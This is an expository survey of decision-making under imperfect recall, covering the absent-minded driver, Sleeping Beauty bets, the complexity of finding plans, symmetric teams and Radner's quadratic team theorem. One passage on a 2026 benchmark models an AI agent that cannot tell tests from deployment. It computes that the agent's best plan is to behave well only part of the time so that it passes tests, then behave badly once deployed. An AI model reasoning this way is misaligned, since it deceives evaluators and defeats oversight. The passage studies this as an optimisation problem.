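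An evidential self avoids the driver's first trap. It compares a payoff of 1 from always exiting with a payoff of 2 from always continuing, and continues. When a problem has only one information set, the self is in effect choosing the whole plan, so only the best plans pass the test.

The evidential self is still stuck in the left-or-right problem because the two choices belong to different information sets and, under the test, a choice in one is not evidence about the other. If each information set comes up at most once, the causal and evidential tests are identical.

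*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a small problem in which the two tests are not equivalent to each other or to optimality. The decision maker first chooses L, C or R. After choosing L, they face the same choice again with no memory of the first. After choosing R, they choose between X and Y. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, the sequence R, Y pays 1, and everything else pays 0.

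| Plan | Expected payoff | Passes causal test | Passes evidential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | yes | no |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |

A single departure from the first plan earns nothing, but mixing L and R at every visit would earn 1.25. Improving on the second plan requires changes in both information sets at once, which neither test covers. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that, in general, every optimal plan passes the evidential test, and every plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one.

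The causal test has an advantage when several players have different interests, because some combination of strategies always passes it. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove this in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* and show why it matters with an example. A driver is fleeing a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the exits. A camera ensures that the driver is caught at the second exit. If the driver continues at each exit with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver escapes with probability p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q). For any q, the driver does best by always exiting or always continuing, but the policeman can counter either plan. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, and no combination of strategies passes the evidential test.

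In one combination that passes the causal test, the driver always takes the first exit and the policeman waits there. A self who continued once would expect the other self to exit in front of the camera. The driver never escapes, but would always escape this policeman by staying on the highway.

### Bets against forgetful reasoners

Each test is paired with its own way of forming beliefs. The usual arguments for these pairings use *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. The standard setting is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of any earlier waking. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, which corresponds to counting trips in the driver's problem, while "thirders" say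 1/3, which corresponds to counting visits.

Piccione and Rubinstein's losing bet carries over to Sleeping Beauty. At every waking, a halfer who considers only the present bet will accept one that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. She wakes twice on tails, so she loses $2 in that case. If she also accepts a fair bet before the experiment that wins $1.50 on tails and loses $1.50 on heads, she loses 40 cents in total on heads and 50 cents on tails.

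Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book of this kind against halfers. Rachael Briggs replied that it works only against halfers who are also causal decision theorists, as *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) recounts. An evidential halfer treats accepting now as accepting at every waking, so she expects to lose 45 cents on the bets at wakings and declines them. An evidential thirder mistakenly counts the second waking twice, once in her probabilities and again in the stakes. Briggs therefore paired causal decision theory with thirding and evidential decision theory with halfing. Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the analysis to forgetful decision problems in general. The 2026 paper, which defends halfers, accepts Briggs's point and argues that causal decision theory is wrong for Beauty's problem.

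The evidential side also has a weakness. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) presents a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential reasoners are certain to lose money, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that Beauty's choice is evidence about what she would do with different but symmetric information. For example, if she could wake in a red room or a blue one and nothing favoured either colour, her choice in one would be a good guide to her choice in the other. An evidential decision theorist would find it hard to deny this. The evidential test described above avoids the problem by linking only visits with exactly the same information, but that restriction looks somewhat arbitrary.

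### How hard it is to find a good plan

Finding the best plan for a forgetful decision maker means maximising a polynomial, such as 1 − c + 2c², over the probabilities in the plan. Conversely, any polynomial in such probabilities is the expected payoff in some forgetful decision problem. For example, to build a problem with expected payoff 2x²y − 3xyz, let x, y and z be the probabilities of choosing "left" at three information sets, and let chance choose between the two terms with equal probability. If chance chooses the first term, the decision maker visits the first information set twice and the second once, and gets 4 for choosing "left" every time. If chance chooses the second term, the decision maker visits each information set once, and gets −6 for choosing "left" every time. Any other choices give a payoff of 0.

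This makes the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. By contrast, a decision maker who forgets nothing can find the best plan efficiently. The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues shows that the problem remains NP-hard even with only one information set and at most three moves on any path.

Stable plans are easier to find. The same paper proves that they are exactly the *first-order optima* of the polynomial, also called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points. At such a point, no small shift in the probabilities raises the expected payoff in proportion to the size of the shift. Gradient methods can find an approximately stable plan efficiently unless the required precision is extremely high. But deciding whether any stable plan reaches a given payoff is again NP-hard, so a planner has no efficient way to make sure that the stable plan it finds is a good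 one.

### The 2026 benchmark

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how good the stable plans that algorithms find are in practice. It introduces 61 test problems, the largest of which have around 20 million positions. Some are random. In others, the decision maker searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but to protect people's privacy it must forget whom it has rejected, like a Battleship player who forgets every miss.

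A third group concerns an AI agent that cannot tell a test from real use. In a simple example, the tester runs up to two simulations, each with probability 4/5, and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well; if it fails a test, it gets 0. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

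The agent's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 2.43. Always behaving badly is also stable, because a single good action rarely gets the agent past both tests, but its payoff is only 2.

The researchers compared several algorithms. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the best plan and can prove that a plan is the best. *Projected gradient descent* is the gradient rule from the 2-1-0 game, with an adjustment after each step so that the probabilities still add up to 1. AMSGrad is a gradient method that adapts its step sizes. *Regret matching* keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, regret matching+, resets negative totals to zero.

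| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the highest payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Projected gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| Regret matching+ | 55 | 43 |

Gurobi converges when it proves that a plan is the best, while the other methods converge when they reach a stable plan to high precision. Most runs had a limit of four hours. Gurobi failed to finish on testing-group problems with more than about 100,000 positions and on problems in the other groups with more than about 20,000. Even on a search problem with about 1,000 positions, it took 84 seconds, while gradient descent reached the same payoff in 0.13 seconds.

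Tewolde and colleagues report that regret matching is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. On the random problems with over a million positions that both methods finished, regret matching+ was only about three to nine times as fast. On the largest of these, it took 23 minutes and reached a payoff of 0.96, while gradient descent took 3 hours 37 minutes and reached 0.94. Regret matching also needs no tuning, whereas the researchers tried four step sizes for gradient descent and 27 settings for AMSGrad and used the best for each.

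On the testing problems, the methods that look for stable plans all reached the same payoffs, which were optimal in every case that could be checked with Gurobi. The methods did less well on the random problems. On one with about 42,000 positions, Gurobi found a plan worth 0.69 before running out of time, while regret matching+ stopped at 0.65 and gradient descent at 0.55. So these algorithms do get stuck at inferior stable plans even in problems that weren't designed to cause this, though the losses were mostly modest.

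There was little theory to explain why regret matching should work here until *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025). It proves that regret matching+ gets within ε of a first-order optimum in a number of steps that grows at most as 1/ε⁴, if its totals start at suitable values. Plain regret matching can take exponentially long, even in a two-player common-payoff game. An action that did badly early on can build up a large negative total, and the method will not try it again until that total rises above zero, however good the action has become. Regret matching+ avoids this by resetting negative totals to zero.

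Regret matching and gradient descent can both end at bad stable plans. In the 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues construct problems in which almost every starting point leads both methods to a plan worth a tiny fraction of the best. They also give a problem with two actions and an expected payoff of 16x²(1 − x)², where x is the probability of choosing the first action. The best plan is to choose each action half the time, for a payoff of 1. Gradient descent finds this plan if it starts nearby. Regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on x = 0 or x = 1, and it stays there because the payoff and the slope are both zero.

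## Identical taxis: teams whose members follow the same rule

The absent-minded driver's two selves must follow one rule because nothing distinguishes them. Separate agents on a team often must also follow one rule. A fleet of taxis may run a single program, and researchers who train several agents together often give them all the same neural network. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) examines how this restriction affects a team with a common payoff.

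The main example has two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of people wants to go home and another wants to go to work, and each taxi chooses a group without knowing the other taxi's choice.

| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto drives home** | 1 | 2 |
| **Auto drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

If Auto drives to work with probability p and Mobile with probability q, the expected payoff is

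J(p, q) = 1 + p + q − 2pq.

The team optimum is 2, with one taxi going each way. If both taxis follow the same rule, then p = q and the expected payoff is 1 + 2p − 2p². This is highest at p = 1/2, so the best common rule is to toss a coin, which yields 1.5. If both always drive home, or both always drive to work, the payoff is only 1.

If Mobile tosses its coin, then q = 1/2, the terms in p cancel, and the payoff is 1.5 whatever Auto does. The same is true with the taxis swapped, so the pair of coin tosses is a Nash equilibrium. But if Auto raises its probability of driving to work by t while Mobile lowers its own by t, the payoff becomes 1.5 + 2t², which reaches 2 when t = 1/2. The pair of coin tosses therefore gives the highest payoff along the line p = q but the lowest along the perpendicular line p + q = 1.

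Two taxis that learn independently by gradient ascent will find the team optimum from almost any starting point, because any difference between p and q grows. If the taxis share one rule, p and q are always equal, so the taxis stay at 1.5.

### Why nobody gains by leaving the common rule

As with the driver, the usual proof that a team optimum is stable does not apply to the best common rule, because when one agent deviates alone, the agents no longer all follow the same rule.

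Emmons and colleagues study common-payoff games in which some players are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their strategies leaves the payoff unchanged. Their first theorem proves that when interchangeable players are required to follow the same strategy, any local optimum under that requirement is also a Nash equilibrium of the game without it, so no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

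The proof uses the same reasoning that showed the driver's best plan to be stable, with agents in place of intersections. Suppose ten interchangeable agents follow a common rule, and one of them could gain by switching to action a. Now suppose each agent instead plays a with probability 0.001 and otherwise follows the old rule. The chance that exactly one agent switches is about 0.0099, and the team then gains on average, whichever agent it is, because the agents are interchangeable. Two or more agents switching might be disastrous, but the chance of that is about 220 times smaller, and the ratio grows as the switching probability shrinks. A small enough shift by everyone therefore raises the payoff, so the old rule was not a local optimum.

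The theorem requires only that the common rule beat nearby common rules, but it implies that no single agent can improve the team's payoff by changing its own rule, however large the change. If each player's payoff differs from the common one by at most ε, the result still holds approximately, in that no player can gain more than 2ε by leaving the rule.

The converse is false. Suppose both groups are large and each needs both taxis, so that the team earns 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. If each taxi tosses a coin, they are again in equilibrium, but the team now earns 0.5 on average, the worst result of any common rule.

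The loss from requiring a common rule depends on which agents must share it. In another of the paper's examples, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach its own butler and the two next to it. The team scores 2 for each group that can get both food and drink, 1 for each that can get only drink, and 0 for each that can get no drink. The theorem covers two versions of this problem. If all four butlers must follow the same rule, the best they can do is to hold drink with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, for an expected total of about 6.6. If only butlers at opposite corners must match, one pair can hold food and the other drink, so every group gets both and the total is 8.

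### When several agents change together

The second theorem covers small changes by several agents at once, which may leave the agents following different rules. In a non-degenerate game, a local optimum among common rules is also a local optimum among all strategies if and only if no agent randomises. Non-degeneracy excludes accidental ties. If no agent randomises, at most one agent may have an equally good alternative. If any agent randomises, the payoff must depend on which actions the agents draw.

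An agent that randomises at an equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it mixes, so it can make one of them slightly more likely without lowering the team's expected payoff. In the taxi game, once Auto shifts towards home, Mobile strictly prefers work, and the team gains if both make small shifts in those directions. With more agents, several may have to shift before any agent has a strict preference, but in a non-degenerate game there is always some group whose shifts create one.

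If nobody randomises and at most one agent has another action that does equally well (a tie), then any other agent who departs alone with a small probability ε costs the team an amount proportional to ε. Two agents might gain by departing together, but they do so with a probability of order ε², which is too small to make up the loss. This argument can fail when more than one agent has a tie. Suppose two agents earn 1 if either plays a, slightly more than 1 if one plays b and the other c, and −10 if both play b or both play c. The best common rule is to play a, but one agent can shift towards b and the other towards c without any loss on the way.

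Instability can hurt a team, even though the nearby alternatives are improvements, because agents react separately. If each taxi has a tiny extra reason to drive home, each one's best response is to drive home for certain, and the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues simulated this in randomly generated games with unstable common rules, choosing the worst tiny disturbance and letting all agents best-respond simultaneously. The average loss ranged from 56% to 90% of the expected payoff, depending on the size of the game.

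A common rule without randomising avoids this, and sometimes it is also the better common rule. Suppose ten robots each choose a, b or c. If all choose a, the team earns 1. If exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, it earns 1 + ε. Anything else earns 0. The team optimum divides the roles, but robots with a common rule can divide them only by lottery. The best lottery has each robot choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. Exactly one robot then chooses b about 39% of the time, so for small ε the team earns about 0.39 on average, against 1 if every robot chooses a. Dividing the roles would have to earn more than 2.58 for the lottery to do better than always choosing a. By the second theorem, the rule of always choosing a is also stable, because the team earns 0 if one robot alone departs from it.

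### How often common rules are unstable

Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate games, to see how often the best common rule randomises. In GAMUT's random games, every payoff is an independent draw between −100 and 100. In its coordination games, the agents earn between 0 and 100 if they all choose the same action and between −100 and 0 otherwise. The researchers generated 100 games of each type for every combination of two to five agents and two to five actions.

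Finding the best common rule is NP-hard, so they made 20 attempts at each game and treated the best result as the solution. Ten attempts used sequential least squares programming, a standard local optimisation method, and ten used the replicator dynamics. The two methods did about equally well. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest games, with success rates for the first method.

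| Games | Best common rule randomises | One run finds it | At least one of ten runs finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 2 players, 2 actions | 36% | 92% | 100% |
| Random, 5 players, 5 actions | 47% | 31% | 91% |
| Coordination, 2 players, 2 actions | 0% | 59% | 99% |
| Coordination, 5 players, 5 actions | 0% | 25% | 92% |

Across all sizes, the best common rule was unstable in 36% to 60% of random games. It was never unstable in coordination games, whose highest payoffs always go to agents who do the same thing. But coordination games were harder to search because each action tends to have its own peak, as in the 2-1-0 game, and a run climbs whichever peak it starts near.

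Single runs of either method found the best solution between 24% and 93% of the time, while ten runs together found it at least 87% of the time. These rates are somewhat too high because the "best solution" was the best of only 20 attempts, half of which were the ten runs being scored. In larger games, all 20 may have missed a better one.

### Agents that share a network

Researchers call it *parameter sharing* when several learning agents all use one network. Every agent's experience then helps to train the same policy, which saves data and computing time. Emmons and colleagues point out that, if the theorem applies, a team at a local optimum of the shared policy cannot raise its payoff by giving one agent its own copy of the network and training that copy further. Any improvement requires changing the policies of at least two agents.

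In the taxi game, every policy earns a retrained taxi 1.5, so it has no incentive to keep tossing a coin and may drift towards one destination. The other taxi can then do better by changing its own policy. Retraining the taxis in turn could therefore succeed by luck, but retraining the ten robots in turn would not, because training would return any robot that drifted away from a.

The paper describes several limits to this result. The proof moves a little probability onto a single action, which some policies can't do. A robot that draws its steering angle from a bell curve can shift or widen the curve, but it can't add 0.1% to the probability of one particular angle. The theorem is also about *mixed strategies*, in which an agent in effect draws a complete plan at the start, whereas learning agents usually randomise afresh at each step. The two are equivalent only if the agent forgets nothing.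 In practice it may be impossible to check how close a trained policy is to a local optimum, and the experiments covered only games that end after one simultaneous choice.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen's *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) tested shared policies on the taxi game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. In this game, two agents succeed if they choose different actions. Six existing learning methods all reached the same result. When the agents sampled from the trained policy, they succeeded half the time, as coin-tossing taxis do. When each agent took the action its policy rated most likely, a common way to deploy a trained network, they never succeeded because they always chose the same action. With three agents and three actions, sampling succeeded 22% of the time, the same rate as choosing at random.

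### Learning a common rule separately

Agents can also arrive at a common rule without sharing a network. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) presents an algorithm built around a question from the economist John Roemer: which action would I want all of us to take? For every state and action, each agent's table holds an estimate of the agent's long-run payoff if everyone takes that action. After each step, the agent learns its own reward and whether all the agents took the same action. It updates its table only if they did.

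The values that an ordinary independent learner is trying to estimate keep changing, because its partners' behaviour changes as they learn. Kant-Q avoids this by updating only on steps where all agents took the same action, so each agent is in effect solving a problem with a single decision maker who acts for everyone. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, if the agents try every common action often enough, all their tables converge to the same values, and that these values identify the best deterministic common policy.

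In the 2-1-0 game, such an agent would compare the payoff of 2 when everyone plays a with the payoff of 1 when everyone plays b, and choose a. It would ignore the mismatches that keep gradient learners stuck at (b, b). It would also find the best common rule in the ten-robot game. It does badly with the taxis because it considers only common actions, each of which earns 1, and cannot represent a coin toss.

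The paper's experiments use games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In a simulated fishery, each agent asks for a catch every month, and the remaining fish then double, up to a limit. With up to 200 agents, Kant-Q learned to ask for 10 tons each, which kept fish in the lake for the full 12 months and gave every agent 120 tons. Independent learners asked for more than 40 tons and emptied the lake in the first month. Rewarding each learner with the team's average catch, which turns the fishery into a common-payoff game, helped a team of five, who averaged 113 tons each at the best setting but split the catch unequally. With 200 learners, the average was no higher than 48 tons at any setting.

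Kant-Q got these results only when the agents agreed on a random seed beforehand, so that they all tried the same action at the same time while exploring. Without the seed, it would take about a million visits for five agents to all try an action that none of them currently favoured, and they failed to learn the policy. The algorithm is also easy to exploit, because an agent facing a partner that always defects gets no updates about cooperating and never detects the defection.

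### Telling identical agents apart

Team members who follow the same rule can still act differently if they observe different things. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two robots that want a resource only one can use. The team gets 6 if the resource goes to a robot with high need and 4 if it goes to one with low need. Each robot is equally likely to have high or low need and knows only its own. If both are cautious, chance decides who gets the resource. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource, and if both are, they destroy it. The best common rule is to be aggressive with probability 1/6 when need is high and cautious otherwise. The team then averages 5.04, compared with 5 if both robots are always cautious. (The paper gives 4.28 instead of 5.04, which is an arithmetic error.) The team averages 5.25 if one designated robot is aggressive only when its need is high, and always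 then, while the other is always cautious.

Whether a team needs different roles depends on how the payoff combines its members' efforts. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) considers agents who each divide one unit of effort among several tasks. If a task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it and the team earns the average score, two specialists on two tasks earn 1, while two agents who divide their effort identically earn at most 0.5. If a task's score is the average or smallest effort, and agents can divide effort freely, specialists have no advantage. In general, specialising can help when spreading the same total effort less evenly among agents raises a task's score.

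Amir and colleagues also trained agents in simulated games such as tag and football, and found that the advantage of separate policies disappeared as the agents' observations became richer. With richer observations, a shared network can choose different actions for an agent near the ball and one near the goal. Some agents can still differ too much to share a network. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes measuring how much agents differ during training and periodically regrouping them so that only similar agents share one.

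The taxis observe nothing that distinguishes them, so they need something else to tell them apart. Patil and colleagues have each agent draw a random number and broadcast it. The numbers rank the agents, and the shared network uses the ranking when it chooses each agent's action. Two taxis that each broadcast k random bits could send the one with the larger number to work. They fail only if the numbers are equal, so they earn 2 − 1/2ᵏ on average. This is 1.5 with one bit, the same as tossing coins in private, and 1.999 with ten bits.

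In the two-agent game and its three-agent version, agents trained this way succeeded every time. Adding random noise inside the network did not help, because agents cannot use one another's noise to divide the roles. Even with ranking, the division can be hard to learn. Training failed with five agents and five actions, where agents choosing at random all pick different actions less than 4% of the time. Ranking made little difference in a task where agents collected food at scattered locations, because their positions already distinguished them.

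### Breaking symmetry over time

Identical agents who meet repeatedly can do without a broadcast, as Haller and Crawford (1990) showed in *Learning How to Cooperate* for players with identical preferences. The taxis can toss coins each day until they happen to go different ways. After that, one can keep going home and the other can keep going to work. Both still follow the same rule for turning past events into actions, but the past now looks different to each of them. The chance of going different ways rises from 1/2 on the first day to 3/4 on the second. The taxis collide once on average before they settle, so the expected loss from starting out identical is at most 1 over any number of days.

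Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, objected that this only replaces one coordination problem with another. Once the taxis have gone different ways, they could keep their roles or swap them every day. Either convention works if both follow it, but if one taxi keeps its role and the other swaps, they go the same way. Over two days, taxis with the same convention earn 3.25 and taxis with different conventions earn 2.75. If nothing favours one convention over the other, each taxi may as well choose at random. They then earn 3 on average, the same as if they ignored the past.

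Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, also concluded that players need an existing convention before they can learn a new one. The difficulty can disappear when there are more options. Suppose two players must coordinate on one of three matching pairs of options and have no shared names for the pairs. If they match in the first round, they repeat their choices. If they don't, exactly one pair remains that neither has tried, and both can choose it in the second round. This is the only best plan, so two players who look for the best plan will both find it.

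The objection is weaker for taxis that run one program, because the programmer can write "keep your role" into it. The objection matters for agents whose designers never agreed on a convention, and for agents that learned different conventions in separate training runs.

Bhaskar's own remedy is to introduce a slight conflict of interest. If one role pays a little more, players who intend to keep their roles will both compete for the better one and collide more often. Players who intend to swap have less reason to compete, so swapping becomes the better convention for both. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, observed this in the laboratory. Participants chose between two unequal prizes and earned money only if they claimed different ones. They chose almost evenly between the prizes at first and, once their claims differed, took turns with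 the better one. A team with a fully common payoff has no better prize to share, so it lacks that reason to prefer taking turns.

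## Marschak and Radner's quadratic team: where individual optimality is enough

The taxis and robots in the previous section choose among a few separate actions. Many teams choose quantities instead, such as how much to produce or how far to open a valve. For a large class of these teams, every Nash equilibrium is a team optimum.

This result comes from early team theory, which grew out of the study of organizations. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) drew on the economics of the firm, statistics, game theory and communication theory, and began with a particularly simple kind of organization. He and Roy Radner developed the theory together and gave the full account in their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*. In an encyclopedia entry, Radner (2018) describes two questions for the theory: how to divide decisions and information among members who share interests and beliefs,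 and what rules those members should follow.

McGuire's *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization* (1961) was an early application. It models bakery drivers who each visit their own grocery customers every day and try to supply them with the right amount of one product. Each driver knows their own route best, but they all work for the same bakery.

### Two factories with separate forecasts

Suppose two factories must respond together to a change t in demand. Their managers choose changes in output, a₁ and a₂, and the firm's cost is

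(a₁ + a₂ − t)² + a₁² + a₂².

The first term penalises missing the demand, and the other two penalise departures from normal output. (Team theorists usually minimise a shared cost, which is equivalent to maximising a shared payoff equal to minus that cost.) Nobody observes t, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each manager sees a forecast, y₁ or y₂, equal to t plus independent noise with the same distribution. The managers cannot compare forecasts.

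Half the variation in a forecast comes from t and half from noise, so manager 1's best estimate of t is y₁/2. This is also the best estimate of y₂, because the noise in y₂ averages zero. If manager 2 follows the rule a₂ = ky₂, manager 1's expected cost has zero slope when

2a₁ + ky₁/2 − y₁/2 = 0,

so the best response is a₁ = (1 − k)y₁/4. If both managers use the same k, each is best-responding when k = (1 − k)/4, which gives k = 1/5. With slopes k₁ and k₂, the expected cost is (k₁ + k₂ − 1)² + 3k₁² + 3k₂², which is 0.60 when both slopes are 1/5.

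If both managers wrongly assumed that they had seen the same forecast, each would choose y/6 and the cost would be 0.611. The equilibrium rule responds slightly more strongly to the forecast, because a manager with a high forecast expects the other forecast to be lower and so expects the other factory to do less.

### Radner's theorem

The pair of rules aᵢ = yᵢ/5 is a Nash equilibrium, but so is (b, b) in the 2-1-0 game. Radner published the argument that separates the two cases in 1962, in the journal version of *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955). Sanjari and Yüksel (2021), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, give the theorem's conditions, which amount to the following:

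- No member's action affects what another member observes. (Witsenhausen's counterexample, the subject of the next section, drops this condition.)
- In every state of the world, the cost is a convex and differentiable function of the members' actions. *Convex* means that the average of two joint actions never costs more than the average of their costs.
- The expected cost cannot fall without limit, and small changes to the plan under examination do not make it infinite.

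If a plan meets these conditions and no member can lower the expected cost by slightly changing its own rule, the plan is a team optimum.

To see why, suppose every member moves a fraction s of the way from its rule in such a plan to its rule in any other plan. The signals do not depend on the actions, so they stay the same as s changes. The cost in each state is therefore a convex function of s, and so is the expected cost.

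When s = 0, the slope of the expected cost is a sum with one term for each member. Member i's term is the average of

(slope of the cost in i's action) × (change in i's action).

Member i's change depends only on its own signal, so for any particular signal it is a fixed number multiplying the average slope given that signal. This average must be zero, because otherwise member i could lower the expected cost by slightly adjusting its action for that signal. Every term in the sum is therefore zero, and so is the slope for the joint change. A convex function with zero slope at a point has its minimum there, so the second plan cannot have a lower expected cost than the first.

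If the cost is strictly convex, as it is for the factories, the team has only one optimum. No pair of rules, however complicated, has a cost below 0.60. *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (de Waal and van Schuppen, 2000) points out that without such a theorem, verifying a plan would mean minimising the cost over all possible rules.

The 2-1-0 game fails the convexity condition. A convex cost corresponds to a payoff that doesn't dip along any line, but this game's payoff dips in the middle of the line p = q and peaks at each end.

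Convexity also removes the difficulty the taxis had with identical rules. If the two managers had different rules, they could swap them without changing the expected cost, since the factories are interchangeable. Averaging the original and swapped plans would give both managers the same rule, at an expected cost no higher than before. Sanjari and Yüksel use this kind of symmetry to prove that identical rules are optimal in a large class of convex teams.

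The managers would gain nothing from tossing a coin together either. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) proves that shared randomness cannot improve the optimum of any team whose signals do not depend on its actions, whether or not the cost is convex. The coin only picks one of several plans, and the best of those plans does at least as well as their average. The taxis needed coins only because they all had to follow the same rule.

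### Why the best rules are straight lines

When several quantities jointly follow a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, the best estimate of one given another is a straight-line function. If the cost is also quadratic, the best response to a straight-line rule is another straight-line rule. Finding an equilibrium among such rules only requires solving linear equations for their slopes, and by Radner's theorem, no curved rule can do better.

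This convenience depends on the distribution. If t could only be 1 or −1, a manager's estimate of t would level off below 1 as the forecast rose, so the best response to a straight-line rule would level off too. Radner's theorem could still show that an equilibrium is optimal, but the equilibrium would be harder to calculate. *Team decision theory for linear continuous-time systems* (Bagchi and Basar, 1980) gives an iterative method that converges to the optimum for two-member teams with quadratic costs, even when the distributions are not Gaussian.

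In the factory example, the managers converge on the team optimum by taking turns to best-respond. If both start by ignoring their forecasts, manager 1 moves to a slope of 0.25, manager 2 to 0.1875, manager 1 to 0.2031 and manager 2 to 0.1992. Over the first three moves, the expected cost falls from 1 to 0.75, then 0.609, then 0.6006.

The managers would also converge if they started from rules that are not straight lines. If manager 2's rule differs from y₂/5, manager 1's best response differs from y₁/5 by minus half the average of that difference, given y₁. Averaging cannot increase the typical (root-mean-square) size of the difference, so each response at least halves it.

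Even when the problem is convex, managers who all respond at once can fail to reach an equilibrium. Suppose five factories have the same kind of costs and forecasts, and their managers all start with a slope of 0. They all move to a slope of 0.25. Each then expects the other four to meet the whole change in demand, so they all return to 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The only equilibrium has slopes of 0.125, and the managers would reach it if they took turns responding.

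### What pooling information is worth

The same method gives the best plan under other arrangements of information.

| What the managers know | Best rules | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change in output | 1 |
| Manager 1 sees one forecast | a₁ = y/4, a₂ = 0 | 0.75 |
| Both see the same single forecast | Each chooses y/6 | 0.667 |
| Each sees a separate forecast | Each chooses its own y/5 | 0.60 |
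| Both see both forecasts | Each chooses (y₁ + y₂)/9 | 0.556 |
| Both know t | Each chooses t/3 | 0.333 |

With separate forecasts, the managers achieve 90% of the saving they would achieve with pooled forecasts. A communication system that let them pool their forecasts would therefore be worth installing only if it cost less than 0.044 per decision.

Shared information can be worth much more when members need to agree. In *Static teams with common information*, Afshari and Mahajan consider four agents who estimate the same unknown number. In one version, the team's loss is the sum of the squared error of each estimate and the squared difference between every pair of estimates. Each agent has a private observation as noisy as the factories' forecasts. An agent that cared only about accuracy would report half its observation. In the best team plan, each agent reports one fifth, because scaling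 down the estimates brings them closer together. The expected loss under this plan is 3.2.

If all four agents also see one common observation of the same quality, the cost falls to 1.78. Giving each agent a second private observation instead would reduce it only to 2.67, even though that adds four observations rather than one. The common observation alone gives a cost of 2, which is lower than the cost with the four private observations alone. The factories, by contrast, do better with two separate forecasts than with one shared forecast, because independent errors partly cancel when the firm adds up its output.

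Afshari and Mahajan also show that the common observation need not reach every agent directly. Each agent can choose part of its action from its private observation, and a coordinator who sees the common observation can send a correction for the agent to add to that part. If the common observation is a video, for example, sending the corrections may require far less communication than sending the video to every agent.

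### A kink in the cost

The game from *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* with payoff 5 − |x + y| − (x² + y²)/10 meets all of Radner's conditions except differentiability. Every point (x, −x) with x from −5 to 5 is an equilibrium. The payoff is 5 at (0, 0), but only 1.8 at (4, −4) and 0 at (5, −5) and (−5, 5).

The proof fails at the step that adds up the members' slopes. At (4, −4), the payoff's slope is −0.2 when either agent moves towards zero alone. If the payoff were differentiable there, the slope when both move together would be the sum, −0.4, but it is +1.6.

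The paper's guarantee for concave payoffs requires only the collective part to be differentiable. A term that depends on only one agent's action can have a kink, because the payoff's slope when agents change their actions together is still the sum of its slopes when each agent changes alone.

Uncertainty can also smooth out a kink. Suppose the middle term is |x + y − t|, where t follows a bell curve centred on zero and the agents learn nothing about it. The average of this term has no kink, so (0, 0) becomes the only equilibrium. But the practical improvement may be small. If the standard deviation of t is 0.01, agents who start at (4, −4) and take turns best-responding move by less than 0.03 at a time.

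Kinks in the payoff function can keep individual best responses from reaching the team optimum, but that optimum may still be easy to find. Radner (1959), in *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, works through an example whose payoff function consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best rules for such a team by choosing them all together.

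### Whole numbers and yes-or-no choices

Two members choose x and y to minimize a shared cost of 10(x + y)² + (x − y)². This cost is smooth and convex, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0), where the cost is 0. If the members must choose whole numbers, (2, −2) is also an equilibrium. The cost there is 16, and it rises to 19 if either member alone moves one step towards zero. If fractions were allowed, that member could lower the cost by taking a smaller step.

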